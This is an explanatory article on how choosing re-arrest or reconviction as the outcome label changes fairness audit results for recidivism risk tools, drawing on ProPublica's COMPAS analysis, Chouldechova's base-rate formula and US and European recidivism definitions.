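# Re-arrest and reconviction as outcome labels in fairness audits of recidivism risk tools

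## What does a fairness audit of a recidivism tool measure?

A recidivism risk tool is a scoring method that estimates how likely a person is to commit a new offence. Courts and corrections agencies across the United States use such tools when they set bail, pass sentence, manage prisoners or decide on parole. A typical tool adds up points for facts such as age and criminal record, and the total places the person on a scale from low to high risk. Because a high score can lead to someone losing their liberty, researchers, journalists and some of the agencies run fairness audits, which check whether the scores work equally well for different groups of people, most often racial groups.

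An audit compares risk scores with labels based on official records, not with reoffending itself, because nobody has a list of everyone who reoffended. To label each person positive or negative, the auditor picks a recorded event, usually a new arrest or a new conviction, and a follow-up window, the period after release or sentence during which new events count. A re-arrest label is positive if police arrest the person for a new offence within the window. A reconviction label is positive if a new offence within the window leads to a conviction.

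### From an offence to a label

A robbery committed after release can make a person's outcome label positive only if police learn of it, and they never learn of many offences. According to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Key Findings from the 2024 NCVS*, police heard about 73% of robberies that year, 69% of aggravated assaults, 40% of simple assaults, 24% of rapes and sexual assaults, and almost half of violent victimizations overall. The survey covers crimes whether or not anyone reported them. As *The Nation's Two Crime Measures, 2015–2024* (Remrey and Tinney, 2026) explains, the FBI's parallel series collects incidents from law enforcement agencies, so it can't count what those agencies missed.

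Drug possession and illegal gun carrying usually have no victim to report them. Police discover them by stopping and searching people, so the record depends heavily on whom they search. These offences make up a sizeable part of the data that auditors use. Lum and Shah (2019), in *Measures of Fairness for New York City’s Supervised Release Risk Assessment Tool*, found that the lead charge was a drug charge in about 30% of the felony arrests in their New York dataset, and weapons possession in another 9%.

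Next, police have to arrest the robber. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, cites FBI figures for 2015 in which police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. (Clearing a crime normally means arresting someone for it, though the count also takes in "exceptional" cases, such as a suspect who has died.)

After an arrest, a prosecutor decides whether to file a charge. A charge can still end in dismissal, acquittal, or diversion (a programme that lets the defendant avoid a conviction). The recorded outcome of the case is called its disposition. A re-arrest label doesn't depend on anything that happens after the arrest, while a reconviction label is positive only if the case ends in a guilty plea or a guilty verdict.

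Two proportions summarise this path for a whole group. Among people in the group who reoffend within the window, police re-arrest a proportion *a*, the arrest probability. Among everyone in the group with a re-arrest, courts convict a proportion *c*, the conviction probability. Both are proportions of people, whereas clearance rates are proportions of offences. Someone who commits ten burglaries gives police ten chances to make an arrest, so *a* may be well above the clearance rate for burglary. A hidden reoffender is someone who reoffends but has a negative label. Police also sometimes arrest people who have done nothing, and a re-arrest label counts those people as reoffenders.

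### ProPublica's audit of COMPAS

The best-known fairness audit is *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, May 2016), published by the news organisation ProPublica. *Machine Bias* examined COMPAS, a commercial tool made by Northpointe (now equivant), using the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. The county used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. COMPAS gives each defendant a recidivism score from 1 to 10, which the company describes as low (1 to 4), medium (5 to 7) or high (8 to 10).

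ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* defines recidivism, for most of its analysis, as a new arrest within two years. The reporters interpreted this as a criminal offence that led to a jail booking and took place after the crime for which the defendant was scored. They excluded traffic tickets, some municipal ordinance violations, arrests for missing a court date, and later charges for crimes that predated the screening. They included misdemeanours, so driving with an expired licence, the article's own example, received the same positive label as armed robbery.

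ProPublica took this rule largely from Northpointe, whose practitioners' guide describes the score as a prediction of a new misdemeanour or felony *offence* within two years. Northpointe's 2009 validation study had counted "a finger-printable arrest involving a charge and a filing", which falls somewhere between arrest and charge. The data therefore recorded arrests, although the guide refers to offences. *Machine Bias* describes the same outcome as people being "charged with new crimes" in one place and as people being arrested for them in another. Neither ProPublica nor Northpointe made much of this at the time.

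Two years of arrests for any offense may also be the wrong outcome for a tool that informs pretrial release. Bao, Zhou and colleagues point out in *It's COMPASlicated* that under American case law, there are few grounds for holding someone before trial other than the risk of flight or violent crime. The two-year window also includes arrests made after the original case had closed, when pretrial release was no longer at issue.

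The audit's main results come from a four-cell table. ProPublica treated a medium or high score as a prediction of recidivism because, according to the company's guide, supervision agencies take more interest in these scores than in low ones. "High risk" below means any score of 5 or more.

| | Tool marked low risk | Tool marked high risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Negative label** (no new arrest within two years) | True negatives: 990 Black, 1,139 white | False positives: 805 Black, 349 white |
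| **Positive label** (new arrest within two years) | False negatives: 532 Black, 461 white | True positives: 1,369 Black, 505 white |

The usual fairness measures are all ratios of these counts. The base rate is the share of a group whose label is positive, which is the bottom row's total divided by the number of people in the group. It is 51% for Black defendants (1,901 of 3,696) and 39% for white defendants (966 of 2,454).

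The false positive rate uses only the top row. It is the share of people with a negative label whom the tool marked high risk, which was 44.9% for Black defendants and 23.5% for white defendants. The false negative rate uses only the bottom row. It is the share of people with a positive label whom the tool marked low risk, which was 28.0% for Black defendants and 47.7% for white defendants. A tool has error rate balance if each rate is the same across groups. COMPAS did not have it, which is why ProPublica called the tool biased.

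Positive predictive value, calculated from the right-hand column, is the share of people marked high risk whose label is positive. It is 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants. A tool has predictive parity if this value is equal across groups. Calibration applies the same idea to each score from 1 to 10, requiring people with the same score to have the same observed outcome rate in every group. A calibrated tool can still lack predictive parity, because "high risk" combines six scores and one group may have a larger share of its high-risk members near the top of that range. That may explain part of the four-point gap in Broward County, where ProPublica found that white defendants' scores were concentrated at the low end and Black defendants' scores were spread evenly.

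False positives and true negatives are defined relative to the label. Someone who reoffends without the label recording it is a false positive if the tool marked them high risk, even though the tool was right. If the tool marked them low risk, they are a true negative, even though the tool was wrong.

### The vendor's reply

Northpointe, now equivant, reanalysed ProPublica's data and rejected ProPublica's conclusion. Its main objection, as summarised in equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, was that ProPublica used statistics that ignored the different base rates of Black and white defendants. By the statistics the company considered correct, the scores were equally accurate for both groups. The company particularly emphasised predictive parity, meaning that Black and white defendants marked high-risk had roughly the same chance of a new arrest. ProPublica's own counts roughly support this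 claim.

Northpointe also objected to ProPublica's cutoff, arguing that merging medium with high scores inflated the false positive rate. Merging them does raise the rate, but the disparity remains without it. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 to 10 as high risk, the false positive rates were 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, a larger ratio than with the merged categories.

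ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* gives two answers on base rates. The first is a regression in which Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score after adjustment for age, gender, criminal history and recidivism. Recidivism was again measured by re-arrest, so the regression cannot account for offences that left no record.

The second answer was the likelihood ratio, which measures how much a high-risk mark multiplies the odds of a positive label. It was 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants. The mark raised the odds more for white defendants, but they started from lower odds. ProPublica inferred that a white defendant with a higher score is more likely to recidivate than a Black defendant with one. That doesn't follow from the ratios, and the table contradicts it, with 59% of higher-scoring white defendants having a new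 arrest against 63% of higher-scoring Black defendants. The ratios support the narrower claim that the mark better separated people with and without a new arrest among white defendants.

Each side had correctly computed a different ratio from the same four cells. Northpointe calculated the share of people marked high risk who had a new arrest, while ProPublica calculated the share of people with no new arrest who had been marked high risk. A judge reading a score has reason to care about Northpointe's figure, since it describes how well a high-risk score predicts a new arrest, while a defendant who is not arrested again has reason to care about ProPublica's.

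Chouldechova quantified the second concern with a deliberately crude sentencing rule, in which everyone marked high risk gets the maximum penalty and everyone else gets the minimum. Among people with negative labels, the average difference in penalty between the groups is the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the maximum and minimum penalties. If the maximum were a year longer than the minimum, the Broward rates would give Black defendants with no new arrest sentences about two and a half months longer, on average, than those of white defendants with no new arrest.

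### Why unequal base rates force a choice

It would be convenient if a better tool could satisfy both sides. Chouldechova showed that, in general, it can't. Write *p* for a group's base rate, PPV for positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates. Then within any group:

FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

This follows from the counts in the four cells and assumes nothing about how the tool works. Among people with positive labels, a share 1 − FNR are true positives. Each true positive comes with (1 − PPV) / PPV false positives, because PPV is the share of true positives in the right-hand column. Multiplying these two factors gives the number of false positives per person with a positive label. Multiplying that by *p* / (1 − *p*), the odds of a positive label, gives the number of false positives per person with a negative label,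 which is the false positive rate. For Black defendants in Broward County, 1 − FNR is 0.72, (1 − PPV) / PPV is 0.59 and the odds are 1.06, and their product is the 44.9% that ProPublica reported. For white defendants the factors, in the same order, are 0.52, 0.69 and 0.65, which gives 23.5%.

If two groups have the same predictive value and the same false negative rate, the last two factors match, so the false positive rates can match only if the base rates do. In Broward County the odds of a positive label were 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants, so such a tool would have a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. If the predictive value and false negative rate are set to their values for all defendants together, the false positive rates are roughly 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. The gap is 16 points, compared with the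 21 that ProPublica found, so the difference in base rates is enough to produce most of the disparity even for a tool that has predictive parity.

An exception is a tool that never wrongly marks anyone high risk, though no real recidivism tool comes close to this. Such a tool has a predictive value of 100%, so the middle factor is zero and the false positive rate is zero in every group, whatever the base rates.

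Otherwise, at least one of these measures has to differ between groups. One option is to equalise predictive value and false positive rates and let false negative rates differ. To lower the Black false positive rate to 23.5% while keeping predictive value at 63%, COMPAS would have had to mark as low risk about 62% of the Black defendants who were later re-arrested, rather than the 28% it did mark. Another option is to equalise both error rates and let predictive value differ, which an agency could do by setting a different cutoff for each group. Chouldechova thinks this may be better in some cases, but it means treating two people with the same score differently because of their race, which many people who dislike the error rate gap would also dislike.

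### Where the base rate comes from

A base rate is the share of people with positive labels, so it depends on the rules for labelling people and for including them in the data. The argument so far treats the base rates of 51% and 39% as facts about the defendants. Northpointe's reply relies on the same assumption, since it complained that ProPublica had neglected those rates.

Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a mistake in the Broward figures. ProPublica had kept people in the two-year dataset if it could observe them for two years *or* if they had a new arrest within two years. People screened after 1 April 2014 were therefore included only if they had a new arrest, and 998 were. With those people removed, the base rates fall to 43% for Black defendants and 30% for white defendants. Predictive values fall to 55% and 49%, so the gap that Northpointe could describe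 as small grows from four points to six, which weakens its defence. ProPublica's headline finding holds up better because the false negative rates barely change and the false positive rates do not change. False positive rates are calculated only from people without a new arrest, and the mistake added none.

The choice of which offences to count has a larger effect. ProPublica also ran an analysis that counted only new arrests for violent crimes and used COMPAS's separate violence score. The base rates calculated from that table are 14% for Black defendants and 9% for white defendants, and the predictive values were 21% and 17%. The false positive rate was still about twice as high for Black defendants, at 38% compared with 18%.

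Re-arrest and reconviction labels both depend on how offences come to be recorded. Let *r* be the share of a group that reoffends within the window, *a* the share of those reoffenders who are arrested, and *c* the share of those arrested who are convicted. Leaving aside arrests and convictions of people who did not reoffend, the base rate is *r* × *a* under a re-arrest label and *r* × *a* × *c* under a reconviction label. An auditor sees only the product and cannot work out *r* from it. A group can have a high base rate because more of its members reoffend or because police arrest more of those who do.

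If the arrest probability *a* was the same for both races in Broward County, the gap between 51% and 39% reflects a real gap in reoffending. But equal reoffending would have produced the same two figures if *a* for white reoffenders was about three-quarters of *a* for Black reoffenders. The COMPAS data cannot distinguish these cases, though researchers have since redone the comparison under assumed amounts of hidden reoffending. Chouldechova called reoffence the true outcome of interest and warned that audits may mislead if groups differ in how often offenders are caught.

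In an example from Lum and Shah, half of Black defendants and half of white defendants reoffend, but police re-arrest every Black reoffender and only half of the white ones, so the re-arrest base rates are 50% and 25%. A tool that predicts re-arrest perfectly has false positive and false negative rates of zero and a predictive value of 100% in both groups. This is the exceptional case in which error rate balance and predictive parity both hold despite unequal base rates. The tool passes every test in this section, even though it marks Black defendants high risk at twice the rate of white defendants, who reoffend just as often. Measured against reoffending instead of re-arrest, its false negative rate is zero for Black defendants and 50% for white defendants.

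## How are arrest and conviction labels built from official records?

A criminal record, or rap sheet, lists a person's arrests, charges, court outcomes and sentences. To turn it into a yes-or-no label, an auditor has to decide which entries count, which jurisdictions to search, how long to follow people, and which date determines whether an event falls within the follow-up period. Each decision can change the base rate, and none has a standard method. *Recidivism* (Das and Butts, 2026), a John Jay College review of American practice, reports that agencies mostly monitor whatever data they can easily get. Police track re-arrests, prison administrators track readmissions, and probation offices track revocations, which end a person's community supervision for breaking its terms.

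The choice of event alone greatly changes the measured recidivism rate. In *Recidivism of Prisoners Released in 30 States in 2005*, a Bureau of Justice Statistics report, Durose, Cooper and Snyder applied six measures of recidivism to the same group of former state prisoners.

| Label is positive if the person had | Within 3 years | Within 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| An arrest | 67.8% | 76.6% |
| An arrest that led to any recorded court outcome | 49.8% | 60.0% |
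| An arrest that led to a conviction | 45.2% | 55.4% |
| An arrest that led to a jail or prison sentence | 36.2% | 44.9% |
| An arrest that led to a prison sentence | 22.0% | 28.2% |
| A return to prison, for a new sentence or for breaking supervision rules | 49.7% | 55.1% |

The rows cover slightly different sets of states (30 for arrests, 29 for court outcomes and sentences, 23 for returns to prison), so small differences between them mean little. But the five-year base rate for largely the same people ranges from 28% to 77%, depending on which outcome is counted.

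### Which events count

A label that counts only felony convictions gives a lower base rate than one that counts any conviction. Some agencies use even narrower definitions. Johnson's *Comparison of Recidivism Studies* gives the example of an agency that counts a reconviction only if it is for the same type of offence as the original.

Counting minor offences captures more of what people did, but states record these offences unevenly. In *Survey of State Criminal History Information Systems, 2022* (Goggins and DeBacco, 2024), the repositories that hold rap sheets in 27 states reported that police routinely cite and release people for violations and misdemeanours without fingerprinting them. Repositories in another 16 states reported that police do so for felonies too. Repositories rely on fingerprints to link an arrest to a person, so such a citation may never reach the rap sheet. Two people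 who commit the same misdemeanour can get different labels because one police force booked its suspect and the other wrote a citation.

Record-keeping also changes over time. Durose and colleagues compared prisoners released in 1994 and 2005 in the same 12 states, adjusting for differences in age, sex, race and original offence. The three-year re-arrest rate rose from 66.9% to 71.6%, but the rate for violent crime barely changed, from 21.3% to 21.8%. Public order offences, such as disorderly conduct, grew from 23% to 36% of first arrests. More complete rap sheets would explain this pattern, though Durose and colleagues could not rule out a change in behaviour.

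A technical violation of probation or parole, such as missing an appointment or failing a drug test, breaks a condition of release without necessarily being a crime. About a quarter of the prisoners released in 2005 were arrested for a probation or parole violation within five years. An auditor interested in new offences would want to exclude these arrests, but that would also exclude some new offences. When police arrest a parolee for burglary, some local agencies record a burglary, some record a parole violation and some record both.

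A return to prison is an even less direct measure of a new offence, because it can also result from a technical violation or an old crime. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied RisCanvi, a risk tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. They point out that courts there can be slow enough for someone to serve a sentence, leave, and return to prison for a crime committed before the first term began. A label based on readmission alone would mark that person as a recidivist.

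### Where to look and for how long

An auditor who searches only one state's records will miss arrests elsewhere. Of the prisoners released in 2005, 10.9% had an arrest outside the releasing state within five years, and an Office of Justice Programs summary of a later study gives 11% for people released in 2012. A single-state search would mislabel at most these shares of people, since some of them were also arrested in the releasing state.

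Longer follow-up windows raise every base rate and can also change how groups compare. Among prisoners released in 2005, 45.8% of Black prisoners and 46.3% of Hispanic prisoners were re-arrested within one year. Within five years, the rates were 80.8% and 75.3%. An auditor would therefore find a meaningful difference in base rates between these groups with a five-year window but not with a one-year window.

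A similar pattern appears in ProPublica's COMPAS data. In *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms*, Han, Greenewald and Shah (2025) compared how quickly police re-arrested people of different races who had the same COMPAS risk category. They found no significant difference with follow-ups of up to seven months, but found one with longer follow-ups, particularly among people marked low risk. The gap may have existed earlier, because a short follow-up captures fewer arrests, which makes any difference harder to detect.

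Long windows also create a practical problem, because a positive label is settled as soon as the event happens, while a negative label has to wait until the window closes. At Singh and Castillo's training-data cutoff, the five-year window was still open for people released between 2015 and 2018, so from those years they kept only the 1,958 people already known to have recidivated. That raised the share of recidivists in the training data from 44% to about 55%. They did this knowingly because it made their models more accurate, and they tested the models on everyone released in 2019, with a full five years of follow-up. Barenstein found the same asymmetry between recidivists and non-recidivists in ProPublica's dataset, where it was a mistake.

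### Which date counts

If a person commits a burglary in month 21 of a 24-month window, is arrested in month 22 and is convicted in month 30, their re-arrest label is positive. Their reconviction label is also positive if the auditor dates the conviction by the offence or the arrest, but negative if the auditor dates it by the judgment, which came six months after the window closed.

The table adds two other histories, and assumes that the auditor reads the records long after every case has ended.

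| Dating rule | Offence in month 21, arrest in month 22, conviction in month 30 | Offence in month 23, arrest in month 26, conviction in month 33 | Offence before release, arrest in month 5, conviction in month 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-arrest, by date of arrest | Positive | Negative | Positive |
| Reconviction, by date of offence | Positive | Positive | Negative |
| Reconviction, by date of arrest | Positive | Negative | Positive |
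| Reconviction, by date of judgment | Negative | Negative | Positive |

The positive labels in the right-hand column are errors, because that person committed no new offence after release. ProPublica avoided such errors by excluding earlier crimes. Dating by offence labels all three histories correctly, but it needs an offence date for every charge.

Dating convictions by judgment in effect shortens the follow-up window. If cases take eight months, an arrest after month 16 can't produce a conviction by month 24. Among the prisoners released in 2005, 43.4% had an arrest within one year and 59.5% within two. If first arrests were spread evenly over the second year, about 11 in 100 prisoners had their first arrest in its last eight months. None of them could get a positive label, even if they were later convicted. Slower courts cause more convictions to be missed, so two groups with the same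 conduct and the same conviction rate would get different base rates if one group's cases took longer.

Dating convictions by arrest doesn't fully solve this, because the auditor still has to stop collecting court results at some point. Durose and colleagues dated convictions this way and followed cases for six months beyond the end of their five-year window. Under the same rule, a 24-month audit would stop at month 30, just as the burglary case ends. One more adjournment would push the conviction past the cutoff and make the label negative. An arrest in the first month would have more than two years to lead to a conviction, while an arrest in the last month would have about six months.

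Singh and Castillo mostly date reoffending by when the offence was committed. Their labelling algorithm skips any case connected with the sentence the person has just finished. For each remaining conviction, it finds the date of the earliest crime committed after release. For people in preventive detention, it uses the date of detention. The label is positive if the earliest of these dates falls within five years of release. Researchers at the Catalan justice department checked samples of the labels and explained the errors, and Singh and Castillo revised the rules until the algorithm's labels agreed with the researchers'.

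### Cases with no recorded ending

Some arrests on a rap sheet have no disposition, either because the case is still open or because the court's decision never reached the repository, and the rap sheet doesn't show which.

In Goggins and DeBacco's survey, states reported that on average 73% of the arrests in their databases had a final disposition at the end of 2022. For arrests in the past five years, which matter most to an audit, the average was 65%. New Jersey reported 96% for these recent arrests, Florida 70%, Alabama 13% and Mississippi 6%. Mississippi attributed its low figures to factors including untrained court clerks, staff turnover, illegible handwriting and a court computer system with no link to the repository. Twenty-seven states had a combined backlog of more than 4.2 million court dispositions waiting to be entered. Even dispositions that arrive may be unusable, since 11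 states could not link a quarter or more of those they received to a specific arrest.

Because of these gaps, people in the 2005 cohort with an arrest but no conviction on record can't all be counted as cleared by the courts. The five-year rate is about 21 percentage points lower in the conviction row than in the arrest row. Roughly 17 of those points come from people who had an arrest but no court outcome of any kind on record, and fewer than 5 from people whose cases reached a recorded outcome other than conviction. Prosecutors had dropped some of the cases without an outcome, and the results of others had gone missing, but the proportions can't be determined from the records.

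The simplest way to handle a missing disposition is to count it as a non-conviction. Suppose everyone in the data from two counties has one arrest, and courts in each county convict 60% of these people. One county sends 90% of its dispositions to the repository and the other sends 50%, and the missing cases don't differ from the rest. The auditor will record convictions for 54% of people in the first county and 30% in the second. If the counties also differ in racial make-up, the result is label bias, meaning a gap between label and reoffending that differs between groups.

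Dropping people with unknown results would work in this example because the results go missing at random. Open cases are less likely to be a random subset, since a guilty plea usually ends a case sooner than a trial does. A more cautious auditor can calculate the conviction rate twice, once counting every missing result as a conviction and once counting none. That gives a range of 54% to 64% for one county and 30% to 80% for the other, whose figure deserves less trust because its range is wider.

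### Diversion and reduced charges

In deferred adjudication, a form of diversion, a court typically postpones the finding of guilt while the defendant completes a period of supervision, and dismisses the case if they succeed. Durose and colleagues counted this as a court outcome but not as a conviction. They also used only the court's initial decision, so a case remained a deferral even if the defendant failed supervision and the court later entered a conviction. An auditor could reasonably count all deferrals as convictions, or only those where the court later entered a conviction.

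The choice between re-arrest and reconviction labels matters more where diversion is common. As Das and Butts note, state policies differ on diverting people after a new arrest, including young people and people with mental illnesses. The same conduct can therefore produce a positive reconviction label in one state and a negative one in another.

Plea bargains complicate any label that depends on the type of offence. Suppose police arrest someone for armed robbery and the person pleads guilty to misdemeanour theft. A reconviction label is positive if it counts any conviction, but negative if it counts only felony convictions or only violent ones. A violent re-arrest label is positive because it uses the arrest charge. The arrest charge may overstate what the person did, and the plea may understate it.

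Thirty states told Goggins and DeBacco that they treat an arrest with several charges as resolved once any charge has a disposition, while 19 wait until every charge has one. In those 30 states, an arrest can appear resolved after a court dismisses a trespass charge, even though a burglary charge from the same arrest is still pending.

### People who were not free to reoffend

All these rules assume that the person was out of custody and could have reoffended. A pretrial tool scores everyone who comes before a judge, but an auditor can see re-arrests only among the people the judge released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

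Leaving detained defendants out of the data can create a disparity between identical groups. Suppose two groups each have 100 defendants, of whom police would re-arrest 40 if all were released. In both groups the tool marks 30 of those 40 as high risk, along with 15 of the other 60, so the false positive and false negative rates are both 25%. Judges release everyone in one group. In the other they detain 20 of the people marked high risk, 14 of whom would have been re-arrested. Among the 80 people released from that group, the base rate falls from 40% to 33%. The false positive rate falls to 17%, because 6 of the 15 false positives were detained, and the false negative rate rises to 38%. An audit of released defendants would therefore show that the tool lacks error rate balance, even though it performed identically on the two full groups.

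Giving detained people a negative label is no better. In the same example, it would raise the false positive rate to 39%, because all 20 detainees had high scores and would count as false positives.

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, estimated how often New York City defendants would miss court or have a new arrest (misconduct) if all of them were released. Judges there released 73% of defendants on average. Cases reach judges more or less at random, and some judges release many more people than others. For each judge and each race, the study measured the share of defendants released and the share of those released who had misconduct. It then extended the trend across judges to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone. With this method, the study estimated that a machine learning algorithm would recommend release for white defendants at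 a rate 8 percentage points higher than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct.

The method depends on the trend continuing beyond the most lenient real judges, and it corrects only for detention. Misconduct still includes re-arrest, so if police are more likely to catch Black reoffenders than white ones, that difference remains in the estimate.

Prison release tools have a milder version of the problem, because almost everyone in the data has left prison but some soon go back. Han and colleagues point out that a return to custody for a non-criminal reason hides any re-arrest that would have followed. If a parole officer sends someone back in month 3 and they stay inside until month 24, they get a negative label after only three months of freedom. Han and colleagues therefore used survival analysis, which counts each person only while they are under observation. The standard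 methods assume that people who leave observation early would have reoffended at the same rate as those who stay, which is doubtful for people who were already breaking the terms of their release.

People who die during the follow-up without being re-arrested are also labeled as non-recidivists if they are left in the data. Durose and colleagues found that 1,595 of the 70,878 people in their sample had died during the follow-up, and rap sheets recorded fewer than a tenth of those deaths. Leaving the dead in the data would have lowered the five-year recidivism rate by about half a percent.

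### What official agencies count

US federal agencies report different re-arrest rates. Johnson, an administrator at the federal courts' administrative office, compared the office's figures for people on federal supervision with those of other agencies. The courts' office reported a five-year re-arrest rate of 27.7%, the Bureau of Justice Statistics reported 43.0%, and the US Sentencing Commission's rate was close to the bureau's. The courts' office counts only serious offences, while the bureau's study also included minor offences and technical violations.

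Johnson also says that leaving out minor offences makes little difference to the courts' figures. If so, most of the 15-point gap must come from technical violations or from differences in the people and periods studied. The courts' office followed people who began supervision over a ten-year span and separated arrests during supervision from later ones, while the bureau followed people who began in a single year and did not separate the two.

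The federal Bureau of Prisons has a broader definition, which counts any re-arrest, whatever its outcome, and any return to federal prison, including for a technical violation (Council on Criminal Justice, 2023). States tend to publish returns to prison, and CSG Justice Center's *50 States, 1 Goal* (2026) compiles state figures on people who return within three years. Das and Butts cite a 2022 count in which 32 states reported actual returns to prison as a key measure, and 29 included revocations that could lead to prison.

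Some bodies use several measures of recidivism instead of choosing one. The Office of Justice Programs' *Racial Equity Considerations When Using Recidivism as a Core Outcome* explains that certain federally funded programmes for released prisoners must report arrests on new charges, new convictions, revocations and reincarcerations.

British measures of reoffending tend to require proof of guilt. The Ministry of Justice's proven reoffending rate for England and Wales follows people for one year after they leave custody, receive a non-custodial conviction or receive a caution. It counts an offence committed in that year if it leads to a conviction or caution within the year or the following six months. A caution is a formal warning for someone who admits an offence, so the rate includes some outcomes that would be classed as diversion under an American conviction label. Scotland publishes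 a reconviction rate, which counts only convictions by a court.

The table sets out the main definitions. A "supervision violation" here means a technical violation with no new conviction.

| Definition | What makes the label positive | Do supervision violations count? | Date that must fall in the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal courts' office, re-arrest | A first arrest for a serious offence | No | Arrest |
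| Bureau of Justice Statistics, re-arrest of state prisoners | Any arrest, apart from most traffic offences | Yes, if they lead to an arrest | Arrest |
| Bureau of Justice Statistics, reconviction of state prisoners | An arrest that leads to a conviction, but not to a deferred adjudication | No | Arrest, with six more months for the court result |
| Bureau of Justice Statistics, return to prison | A new prison sentence, or a return for a violation | Yes | Arrest or violation |
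| US Bureau of Prisons | Any re-arrest or return to federal prison, whatever the outcome of the arrest | Yes | Re-arrest or return |
| Catalonia, penal recidivism | A new prison sentence that the person enters prison to serve | No | Offence, or detention for people in preventive custody |
| England and Wales, proven reoffending | An offence that leads to a conviction or a caution | No | Offence, with six more months for the conviction or caution |

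## How does changing the label change the measured error rates?

Suppose an auditor repeats an audit with a reconviction label instead of a re-arrest label, keeping the same scores, cutoff, people and follow-up window. The label changes only for people who were re-arrested but not reconvicted, and it always changes from positive to negative. Among these people, those the tool marked high risk change from true positives to false positives, and those it marked low risk change from false negatives to true negatives.

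If the auditor dates convictions by arrest, switching from re-arrest to reconviction never changes a label from negative to positive, because every conviction counted then stems from a re-arrest inside the window. Dating convictions by offence creates a few exceptions, which the formulas below leave out.

### The same chance of conviction at every score

Let *p* be the share of a group with a re-arrest, and let *c* be the group's conviction probability, the share of those people whom courts convict. Assume for now that courts convict re-arrested people with a score of 9 as often as those with a score of 2. If FNR, PPV and FPR are the group's false negative rate, positive predictive value and false positive rate under the re-arrest label, the reconviction label gives:

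New base rate = *cp*

New FNR = FNR

New PPV = *c* × PPV

New FPR = [FPR(1 − *p*) + (1 − *c*)(1 − FNR)*p*] / (1 − *cp*)

Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, proved equivalent results for changing the label from reoffending to re-arrest. Their algebra requires only that the positive labels under the narrower definition be a random subset of those under the wider one, so it applies equally to changing the label from re-arrest to reconviction.

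The false negative rate stays the same because it measures the share of people with positive labels who had low-risk scores. If 30% of re-arrested people had low-risk scores, and courts convict the same fraction of them as of other re-arrested people, then on average 30% of convicted people had low-risk scores too. The match may not be exact. Fogliato and colleagues point out that even when every case has the same chance of dropping out, the cases that do drop out may happen to cluster at one end of the scale. The new rate is also based on fewer people. With half as many positive labels, its standard error is about 1.4 times as large, so a small change in the rate may be due to chance.

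Predictive value falls because its denominator, the number of people the tool marked high risk, stays the same when the label changes, while the number of those people with a positive label shrinks to a fraction *c* of what it was.

The denominator of the false positive rate is everyone with a negative label, which under the reconviction label is a share 1 − *cp* of the group. Usually, most of these people were not re-arrested, and the tool marked them high risk at the old false positive rate. The rest, a share (1 − *c*)*p* of the group, were re-arrested but not convicted, and the tool marked them high risk at the rate 1 − FNR. The new false positive rate is the average of these two rates, weighted by the number of people in each set.

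Any tool that does better than guessing marks re-arrested people high risk more often than other people, so its false positive rate rises when the label changes from re-arrest to reconviction. Let *w* be the share of people without a conviction who do have a re-arrest. The false positive rate rises by *w* × (1 − FNR − FPR), where FNR and FPR are the error rates under the re-arrest label, so the rise is largest for the tools that predict re-arrest best. The false positive rate of a tool that predicted re-arrest perfectly would go from zero to *w*. In a group where police re-arrest half the people and courts convict half of those, *w* is one-third.

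### Two groups with different conviction probabilities

An invented example shows how far changing the label can shift a comparison between groups. Groups A and B have 1,000 people each. In group A, police re-arrest 500 people. The tool had marked 350 of them high risk, along with 200 of the 500 who were not re-arrested. In group B, police re-arrest 400 people. The tool had marked 220 of them high risk, along with 130 of the 600 who were not re-arrested. Courts convict half of the re-arrested people in group A and 70% of those in group B.

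| | Group A, re-arrest | Group A, reconviction | Group B, re-arrest | Group B, reconviction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 350 | 175 | 220 | 154 |
| False negatives | 150 | 75 | 180 | 126 |
| False positives | 200 | 375 | 130 | 196 |
| True negatives | 300 | 375 | 470 | 524 |
| Base rate | 50% | 25% | 40% | 28% |
| False negative rate | 30.0% | 30.0% | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| Positive predictive value | 63.6% | 31.8% | 62.9% | 44.0% |
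| False positive rate | 40.0% | 50.0% | 21.7% | 27.2% |

When the label changes from re-arrest to reconviction, 175 of the 350 true positives in group A become false positives because they have no conviction, in addition to the existing 200. Another 75 people move from false negative to true negative. Group B loses a smaller fraction of its positive labels, so its figures change less.

When re-arrest is the label, the groups' predictive values are within one percentage point of each other. The tool therefore nearly satisfies predictive parity, and its vendor could defend it much as Northpointe defended COMPAS. The gap grows to 12 points when reconviction is the label. Less than a third of the people in group A who are marked high-risk are reconvicted, so anyone who judges the tool by predictive parity would conclude that it overstates the risk of people in that group.

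The gap in false positive rates widens as well, from 18 points to 23. (As a ratio it hardly changes, with group A's rate about 1.8 times group B's under either label, so an audit that reports only ratios would miss the change.)

Switching between re-arrest and reconviction reverses which group has the higher base rate, which undermines the defence that unequal base rates explain unequal error rates. Chouldechova's formula linking base rates to error rates holds for any yes-or-no label, so auditors can use it to calculate how large a gap in error rates the base rates alone would produce.

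If a tool's predictive value and false negative rate in each group equalled those for all 2,000 people together, its false positive rates under the re-arrest label would be about 37% in group A and 24% in group B. A vendor could therefore reasonably attribute 12 of the 18 points in the measured gap to base rates. Under the reconviction label, the same calculation gives 36% in group A and 42% in group B. Group A's measured rate is still 23 points higher than group B's, so base rates can't explain the disparity under this label.

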